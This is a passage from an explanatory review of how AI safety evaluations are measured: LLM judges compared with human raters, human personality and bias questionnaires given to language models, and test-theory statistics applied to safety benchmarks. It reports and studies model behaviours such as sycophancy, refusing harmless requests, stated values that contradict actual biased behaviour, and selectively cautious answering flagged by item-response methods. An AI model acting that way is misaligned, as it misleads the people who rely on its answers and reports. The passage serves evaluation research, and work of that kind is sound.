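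The dataset doesn't record which other answers people would have accepted, and the result depends heavily on what we assume about this. If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet's figure is 61% and Mistral Small's is 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet's falls to 42% and Mistral Small's rises to 100%. The case study therefore doesn't establish which judge is better, but it shows that ordinary yes-or-no labels may not contain enough information to decide.

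### Can a model take one rater's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the question of whether agreement is high enough with a comparison between the model and a human rater. The test needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both. The model beats the person if:

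Model's share of items > person's share of items − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people by a statistically significant margin, after correcting for multiple comparisons. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine datasets with some form of prompt.

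This makes the standard fairer, since people don't agree perfectly with each other either. But a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority answer, so the test rewards conformity even where a minority has good reasons to disagree. Calderon and colleagues also warn that weak human raters can make the test easier to pass. And a cost allowance is harder to defend in safety work, where the harm from missing a dangerous output may far outweigh the expense of hiring a rater.

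When harm is rare, a useless judge can also win this comparison. Suppose each person calls 2.5% of outputs harmful, as in the earlier example, and the judge calls everything safe. The judge ties with each person on at least the 97.5% of outputs that the person calls safe. Even if the person scored 100%, subtracting an ε of 0.1 would leave 90%, so the judge would win. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a judge of rare harm would need it or something similar.

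A newer version, AltRA-Test, handles this case better. Omar and colleagues take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and compare alpha before and after. The model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by no more than 10%. Three people who agree as often as the raters in the rare-harm example have an alpha of 0.38. Replacing one of them with the judge that calls everything safe lowers alpha to about 0.19, a much larger drop than the 0.06 the test allows. The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item.

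Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. One dataset, of small photographs, has known right answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were also accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on an objective task. It doesn't carry over to judgements about harm, where people and the model may make the same mistake, which the researchers acknowledge the test can't detect. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

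On DICES-350, which is right at that limit, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters and used each model's best prompt. They then repeated the test for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues interpret this as misalignment with that group that pooling had hidden. But a model can also fail because a smaller group provides too little data to show that the model is good enough. These failures are a reason to collect more ratings from Latinx raters before using the three models as judges.

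### Comparing distributions and counting errors

Another proposal is to have the judge reproduce the raters' disagreement. If six people in ten call a comment toxic, the judge should call it toxic in about six runs out of ten. This avoids forcing one answer onto a disputed item, but it needs many raters, since with three people the measured share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population for 30% of items. It is also unclear why a model's randomness should represent differences between people. A judge could match the overall split without identifying which people object or why.

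Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two distributions. A common choice, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. On Civil Comments, Guerdan and colleagues selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 using one order and Mistral Small using the other, even when they assumed that the recorded votes fully captured what raters thought.

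For rare and serious harm, the most useful report is often a simple count of the harmful outputs the judge misses and the safe ones it flags, listed separately for each type of harm and each attack. The table in *SARSteer* gives these counts for one overall category and shows that the judge's errors are mostly false alarms. An operator can then decide whether that is acceptable, which they couldn't do from kappa alone.

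Error rates still require a trusted reference label, so they don't resolve disputes about what counts as harm. Estimating them also requires enough harmful examples in each category, and confirming a low false positive rate requires many harmless ones. Error rates measured on one model's responses may not apply to another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

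### Low agreement as a warning

Agreement statistics can still reveal errors. If each output has one right answer and two raters disagree on 30 outputs, they made at least 30 errors between them. High agreement doesn't set a maximum in the same way, because both raters could be wrong about every output on which they agree. A researcher can therefore more safely reject a judge for disagreeing with reliable labels than accept one because of agreement.

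Calderon and colleagues note that disagreement can also reveal problems with the task itself, such as unclear instructions, unsuitable raters or a question that has no single answer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compares the scorers from five safety benchmarks on the same responses. On one set of prompts, the share of responses marked unsafe ranged from 12% to 97%, depending on the scorer. The items that divided the scorers most included many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others marked a response unsafe only if it gave usable instructions. Averaging the five verdicts would have hidden this difference in how the scorers defined "unsafe".

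Another option is to remove the disputed items. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces a smaller benchmark of the 41 types of harmful request that judges labelled most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the selection used the judges' results on the same data. The smaller benchmark also leaves out the requests that judges find hardest to assess, so a good result on it is weak evidence about those harms.

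## What do human psychological tests measure when a language model takes them?

A language model's score on a psychological test summarises its responses to statements such as "I am talkative". People's responses predict their behaviour to some extent, because psychologists chose and calibrated the statements by testing them on people. Language models can also respond consistently, and their scores on related tests can correlate as theory predicts. But researchers who compared models' scores with how the models behaved mostly found a weak relationship, and sometimes an inverse one, so a reassuring score is poor evidence that a model will behave well.

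### How psychologists build a test

To measure a trait such as extraversion, psychologists write statements, called items, that they expect extraverts to agree with more than other people do. A sample of the people the test is meant for rates each item, often from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The psychologists then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together and to explain the pattern with a small number of underlying traits. The best-known personality tests measure five traits, called the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

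If an item doesn't vary with its intended trait, psychologists rewrite or drop it and collect new answers. They also check reliability, often with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items for a trait vary together. They use the test to score individuals and predict those individuals' behavior only after this calibration.

A simple model of a single item is:

X = τ + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer and ξ is the person's level of the trait, with 0 as the average. The intercept τ is the typical answer of an average person, the loading λ is how much the answer changes per unit of the trait, and ε is noise. If the intercept is 3 and the loading is 0.8, a person one unit above average typically answers 3.8. In a group with an intercept of 3.8 and a loading of 0, people typically answer 3.8 whatever their level of the trait, so that level can't be inferred from the answer.

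Measurement invariance rules this out. It requires people with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of answers, F, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

In the item model, this means the intercept, the loading and the noise are the same in every group. Researchers can use weaker versions for some purposes, but Zhicheng Lin (2026) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that comparing the average scores of people and models requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. For ratings on a short scale, the equivalent requirement is that both groups switch from one answer to the next at the same levels of the trait.

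### A human-looking score from a constant answer

Test designers usually word some items in the opposite direction, so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. On a five-point scale, they score these reverse-keyed items by subtracting the answer from 6. A model that always answers "4" would get this result for extraversion:

| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am talkative | 4 | 4 |
| I am quiet | 4 | 2 |
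| Average | | 3 |

Always answering "1" or always answering "5" would also give an average of 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a 3 looks human. They argue that comparing averages is a weak test of whether a model has a personality. A researcher can call a score near the middle human-like and a score far from it a different personality, so no result counts against the claim that the model has one.

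Zhicheng Lin cites one study in which language models agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and another in which factor analysis grouped items mainly by scoring direction rather than content. Psychologists call a habit of agreeing with everything acquiescence. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' stated traits with their decisions, notes that acquiescence can make Cronbach's alpha misleading. If all the items for a trait are scored in the same direction, answers from respondents who differ only in how readily they agree will correlate across items, and alpha will be high.

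Some human tests include checks for respondents who give the same answer to nearly every question. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. One of the test's scales for detecting inconsistent answers flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded the model. Reverse-keyed items can therefore expose constant answering, but only if researchers look beyond the average score.

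### One item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues compared loadings for the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure openness. The human figures come from 470 people. For the comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same 60-item test 100 times and treated each run as a separate respondent:

| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
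| Openness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Because these answers are standardised, the squared loading is the share of variation that the trait explains. Openness explains 36% of the variation between people on this item, but only about 6% of the variation between GPT-4's runs, hardly more than neuroticism does. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each one the same way every time.

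A weakness of the comparison is that a hundred people have different personalities, whereas a hundred runs of one model differ only through random choices during text generation. If the runs don't differ in any lasting trait, one would expect low loadings. The result therefore shows that the test doesn't work on repeated runs of GPT-4, but not whether it could distinguish one model from another. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating runs as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as different characters.

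They argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and instead develop tests based on how AI systems differ from each other. For example, anxiety may be meaningless for a language model, and some traits that matter in models may have no human equivalent.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

A test could still be useful, whatever its loadings, if its scores predicted behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity.

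To measure reliability, the researchers counted how often a model's answer stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. They reworded every item while keeping its meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and changed the final punctuation from a colon to a question mark. People also react to rewording, so the researchers recruited 150 people in the United States to answer both versions of the questionnaires, and kept the responses of the 144 who passed the attention checks.

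Most models were about as consistent as people when the wording changed. Reversing the options did much more damage, although earlier research suggests that it has little effect on people. On the racism scale, some of the shares of unchanged answers were:

| Model | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 28% | 87% |
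| Mistral-Large 123B | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 70% | 64% |

Gemma 3 1B always changed its answer when the order of the options changed, but never when the punctuation did. A model that chose options by their position in the list and ignored their meaning would answer this way. Jung and colleagues describe the overall reliability of the three tests as moderate.

Next, they checked whether scores on different tests were related in the ways that theory and human studies predict. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that gave more weight to authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and models that gave more weight to fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations have the expected sign, but with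 only 17 models, each counted once, none reaches the size of about 0.49 needed to pass the usual two-sided significance test.

The decisive comparison was with behaviour on realistic tasks, which 16 of the models could do well enough to be scored:

- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers compared how often stereotypically male and female words appeared.
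- For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The score was the difference in an index of neighbourhood advantage, based on measures such as income and unemployment.
- For morality, models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a given moral value, and matched human labels on 88% of a sample of 100.

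Every correlation between test score and behaviour was negative or weakly positive. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but it used the most stereotyped wording of all 16 models in its letters.

The racism result is the more convincing of the two. Differences between models were large, and within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale while favouring white users more. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap in neighbourhood advantage rose from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. General ability may explain both trends. A more capable model is more likely to identify both the acceptable answer on a questionnaire and the wealthy neighbourhoods in a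 city. Gemma 3 1B treated white and Black users almost identically, perhaps because it had too little information about the cities to do otherwise. Even if ability explains the negative correlation, the questionnaire would still mislead anyone who used it to choose a model.

The sexism result is weaker because of how the researchers counted words. Their list of "communal" words, a stereotypically female category, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose two 300-word letters are identical except for the pronouns, and each has ten other communal words. If Kelly's letter uses "her" 11 times and Joseph's uses "his" 8 times and "him" 3 times, the count is 21 for Kelly and 13 for Joseph. The odds ratio for the category is then:

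(21/279) / (13/287) = 1.66

A value above 1 counts as stereotyping, even though the letters describe the two candidates identically. The final score averages five categories, so this error alone would raise it to only 1.13 if the other four were all 1. But the models' scores only ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so differences in how often they use pronouns could affect their ranking.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire would measure how a model handles openly sensitive questions and miss biases that appear when nobody mentions the topic.

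### The case for testing models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity. They simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five versions of the instructions and five versions of the answer scale.

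Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, did far better than untuned ones. For Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned Google model, the average reliability figures were in the mid to high 0.90s. For the untuned version, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. A negative alpha means that items meant to measure the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. The two questionnaires agreed best for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, with an average correlation of 0.90 between the questionnaires' scores for the same trait. For the untuned Llama 2 models, the correlation was about zero.

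These are good results by the standards of human testing, and they show that models don't always answer questionnaires at random. It is less clear what they show about personality. The simulated respondents differ because their prompts differ, so high reliability shows that a model can work out how a described character would answer and consistently answer that way. Serapio-García and colleagues also tested what they call criterion validity by comparing personality scores with scores on other questionnaires. But a model that knows aggressive people are rarely agreeable could produce the expected correlations even if its scores didn't predict anything it does.

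In one experiment that did involve behaviour, researchers told models to adopt a trait at a chosen strength, such as "extremely" talkative. The instruction changed both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote, which is evidence that an assigned personality carries over from one format to another. But the same instruction was in the prompt both times, so the experiment doesn't show that questionnaire scores can predict how a model will behave without such an instruction.

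Vasiliuk and colleagues also used characters, and went further in adapting the scoring. Clinicians convert MMPI scores to a scale on which the average person gets 50 and each 10 points is one standard deviation. The researchers recalculated the average and standard deviation using answers from 41 language models. Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the human figure. Strong instructions to show a trait moved the scores of large instruction-tuned models in the right direction at least 98% of the time.

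Recalculating the norms solves part of the calibration problem, because models are no longer compared with the average person, but it doesn't establish what the test items measure. A depression score of 70 now means two standard deviations above the average for models playing characters. That score has no known connection to clinical depression or to anything the model will do.

### One respondent or many?

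Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a respondent. The choice determines what kind of variation the statistics describe:

| Each respondent is | Used by | Respondents differ in |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Jung and colleagues | Training and design |
| One run of a model | Sühr and colleagues | Random choices during generation |
| A character played by a model | Serapio-García and colleagues, Vasiliuk and colleagues | The description in the prompt |

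Jung and colleagues treated a model as an individual, as most people who give these tests to models do. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis need a suitable sample of individuals, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, so Jung and colleagues left both out. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are variants of a few originals. Because these variants are related, adding more of them to a study may do little to make the sample more representative.

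Whether to count each model or each character as a respondent depends on the claim being tested. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether models with different scores behave differently, so each model should count as one respondent. A company that gives one model several characters needs to know whether the characters' scores predict their behavior, so it can count each character as a respondent. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. For example, a model might both report and take more risks when playing characters described as reckless, even if the models that describe themselves as the most careful take the most risks.

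### Questions written for AI

Questions about the behaviour of AI systems should work better than human tests if the problem is that human tests concern human traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors were nearly the same in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

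Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. New questions can therefore improve the choice of traits without fixing the basic weakness of asking a model to describe itself.

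Using another model to check the questionnaire could have hidden the problem. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from LLM judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it comes from a single, barely significant test. The difference fits the broader evidence that language models share mistakes.

The failure of one self-report questionnaire doesn't rule out other kinds of AI-specific tests. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiling each system from its behaviour under controlled changes, on attributes such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. They note that a model can write "I may be wrong" while its confidence remains badly matched to its accuracy. This approach keeps the methods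 of psychological measurement but drops the assumption that a system's description of itself is a good starting point. Each attribute would still need evidence that it predicts behaviour outside the test.

### Stated intentions and later behaviour

Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a particular intention predict them better, with correlations of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked whether earlier studies had used the wrong kind of questionnaire. They gave 11 models a Big Five test and questions about the exact behaviour being measured, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a card game about risk. They varied settings such as the temperature and the instructions, and calculated the correlation between answers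 and behaviour within each model.

The Big Five scores predicted nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07. The specific questions did much better, but the result depended on whether the questionnaire was still in the conversation when the model did the task:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
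| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire appears to have influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Models described themselves similarly in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). If a developer put the questions and the task in one conversation, the test would appear valid but would not predict behaviour in ordinary use, when no questionnaire comes first.

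The negative figures for stereotypes mean that models gave more stereotyped responses in settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but it is still a bad property for a safety test. Averages also hide large differences between models. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving models characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the link with behaviour.

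### "Dark triad" scores and stated values

Some researchers have given language models tests of the "dark triad": Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. These scores may not give reliable early warning of manipulative behavior. A low Machiavellianism score shows only that a model rejected statements approving of manipulation. Developers train models to reject such statements, so the score may reflect that training and be a poor guide to what the model does when deceiving someone would help it finish a task. A high score is also ambiguous, because the model could be agreeing with statements regardless of their content or playing a character described in the prompt.

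Jung, Contreras, Kocielnik and their colleagues did not include dark triad tests in their comparisons of test scores with behaviour, so their results don't prove that dark triad scores fail too. But the results do mean that nobody should assume these scores work. Before using one as a warning sign, a researcher would need to show that it predicts manipulation in separate conversations and across the models being compared.

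Stated values need the same evidence. On the moral dilemmas, each of the five values that models endorsed in the questionnaire was at most weakly related to the advice they gave. The greater danger is that a low sexism score might falsely reassure a developer into releasing a biased model. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, quotes Serapio-García as saying that there is no point in setting up rules "if you don't know what you're measuring". That is a good argument, on either side of the debate, for validating tests before regulators rely on them.

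For most safety questions, it is better to measure the behaviour itself. Psychological theory can still help researchers decide what to look for, as the distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism did for the reference letters. Questionnaires are most useful when the answers are the behaviour of interest. For example, the racism scale includes the claim that Black people would be as well off as white people if they "would only try harder". If a public chatbot agrees, its developer has found a harmful output, whether or not the answer predicts anything else.

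## Can test-theory statistics show what a safety benchmark measures?

Statistics from educational and psychological testing can show that a benchmark's single score mixes different behaviours, or that two benchmarks with the same label rank models differently. They are less reliable for identifying how many traits underlie the scores, or what those traits are, because the scores usually come from a few dozen related models. The most reliable findings recur in different sets of models, or come from experiments that change one part of a test at a time.

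In the studies below, researchers borrow only the statistics from human testing, whereas giving a model a human personality test also borrows the questions. The researchers treat each model as a test-taker, each benchmark prompt as a test item, and a safe response as a correct answer.

### How much one item can tell

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the test-takers' abilities and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes an item is:

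P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its level of the trait, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The formula assumes that ability accounts for everything the items have in common, so once ability is known, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even for models with no memory between items, because two items may both depend on another skill.

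The information an item gives about a model's ability is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information about a model that passes it half the time, but only 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.04 units about a model that passes it 99% of the time. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five such items therefore give a standard error of 0.2 at a 50% pass rate and about 1 at a 99% pass rate, which is as large as the typical spread between models.

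In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this formula to shorten benchmarks. For several benchmarks, they could estimate a model's full score from about ten items, each chosen based on the model's results so far, at 1% to 3% of the cost. But "information" in this formula means information about how models rank. A prompt that every current model refuses doesn't help rank them, so a shortened test will probably leave it out, even though a developer would want to know if a new model complied with it.

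IRT also identifies improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set a threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models, and it caught at least 80% of the cases in which they had told a model to be extra cautious on selected items. If 1 model in 100 were selectively cautious in this way, more than 90% of the flagged models would be ordinary.

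### Does one trait explain HarmBench?

HarmBench is a set of prompts that ask for harmful material, and is part of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford University. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which prompts each model passed. Models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of the four leaderboard datasets they considered. Only HarmBench, where models passed 67%, left enough variation to analyse.

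The data covered 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A response passed only if two LLM judges both gave it a perfect score. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several models to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden results. They used log-loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The last column below converts it into the (geometric) average probability given to what actually happened:

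| Abilities assumed for each model | Log-loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One, with an extra parameter for lucky passes | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one for each kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each harm topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row is suspicious. The two-parameter formula includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so a good fit should match the training data at least as well. The paper's fit statistics imply that it matched worse, with a training log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31 for the equal-discrimination version, so the fitting procedure evidently went wrong. Stewart and colleagues base their main comparison on 0.322, the best result for a single ability. Using three abilities still gave better predictions in all five random splits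 of the data.

Much of that advantage comes from the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct requests from those with context improved log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the average probability assigned to the actual outcomes from about 75% to 76%. They suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised rather than on its tendency to refuse. The case for reporting copyright separately is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case for dividing up the remaining items.

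The researchers also looked for differential item functioning, which is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall ability and found 13 items that the two groups still passed at different rates. When they matched models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. Combining copyright and refusal items in one ability score could have produced the other differences. But the separate ability estimates were calculated from the same items being tested, so matching on them may also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

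### Agreement between benchmarks

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging a test by its correlations with other tests. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less, even if they share a format (discriminant validity). If two anxiety questionnaires correlate no more strongly with each other than with a vocabulary test, at least one of these tests is probably mislabeled.

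In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended on whether models followed an answer format. Among the remaining 48, the average correlation between model rankings was 0.29 higher for benchmarks of the same capability than for benchmarks of the same safety concept. Rankings from tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others in the same group. The capability tests did not clearly distinguish reasoning from knowledge, since tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with each other.

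Bias scores clustered by the design of the test more than by the type of bias measured. The average correlation between race and gender scores on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between gender scores on two different benchmarks. A company that reports low gender bias on one test therefore has little reason to expect the same result on another.

Desai and colleagues also report that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept. In one version of the analysis, sharing an LLM judge had a large effect and sharing a concept had none. The comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, but it can hardly separate format from concept, because all the tests scored by an LLM judge were refusal tests and only one refusal test used another format.

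### Swapping the prompts and the scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* has a better design for this question. The researchers ran 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scorers. A model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. Even without that comparison, the scorers' different verdicts on identical responses show that the choice of scorer matters.

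The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank throughout. Models in the middle did not, and one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions. The study then applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison to each type of harm:

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
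| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For privacy, a model's rank depends more on the choice of benchmark than on how the model handles privacy. For fraud, the benchmarks agree well, but only about as well as they do across different harms, so the high correlation may reflect a general willingness to comply. Three of the 13 models had been altered to stop them refusing. Such models tend to score as unsafe on any test, which raises correlations both within and across harms.

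Answer format can have a similar effect to the scorer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The share of answers that did not simply flatter the user's view rose by 19.6 percentage points, and scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, rose by 4.8. Open answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need an LLM judge, so these figures combine the effects of format and scorer.

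### How far a score generalises

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into parts. Some comes from lasting differences between models, and some from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. If *n* is the number of benchmarks, and if there is no other source of error, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark) / n]

A G near 1 means that models would keep their positions on a different set of similar benchmarks. If the variation specific to each benchmark is four times the variation between models, G is 0.2 with one benchmark, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with sixteen.

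Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into steps or split it between several calls to the model. The study scored 60,112 responses. For the five models with complete data, G was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58.

Gringras rightly concludes that the interval is too wide to justify using one composite safety score to decide whether to release a model. But the interval doesn't show that a composite is worthless either, because five models are too few to settle the question. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites the analysis as evidence of near-zero generalizability, which goes further than these figures allow.

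### Safety scores that track capability

Two tests can also agree because both reward general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer:

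| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions the passage answers | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions the passage leaves open | −0.37 |
| HarmBench under three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability.

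The Brier score, a metric borrowed from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Researchers have used it to measure calibration, meaning whether a model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, but the score also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, and another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

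A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety, since more capable models may be better at avoiding false claims. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that in that case safety researchers should work on problems that won't improve by themselves. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

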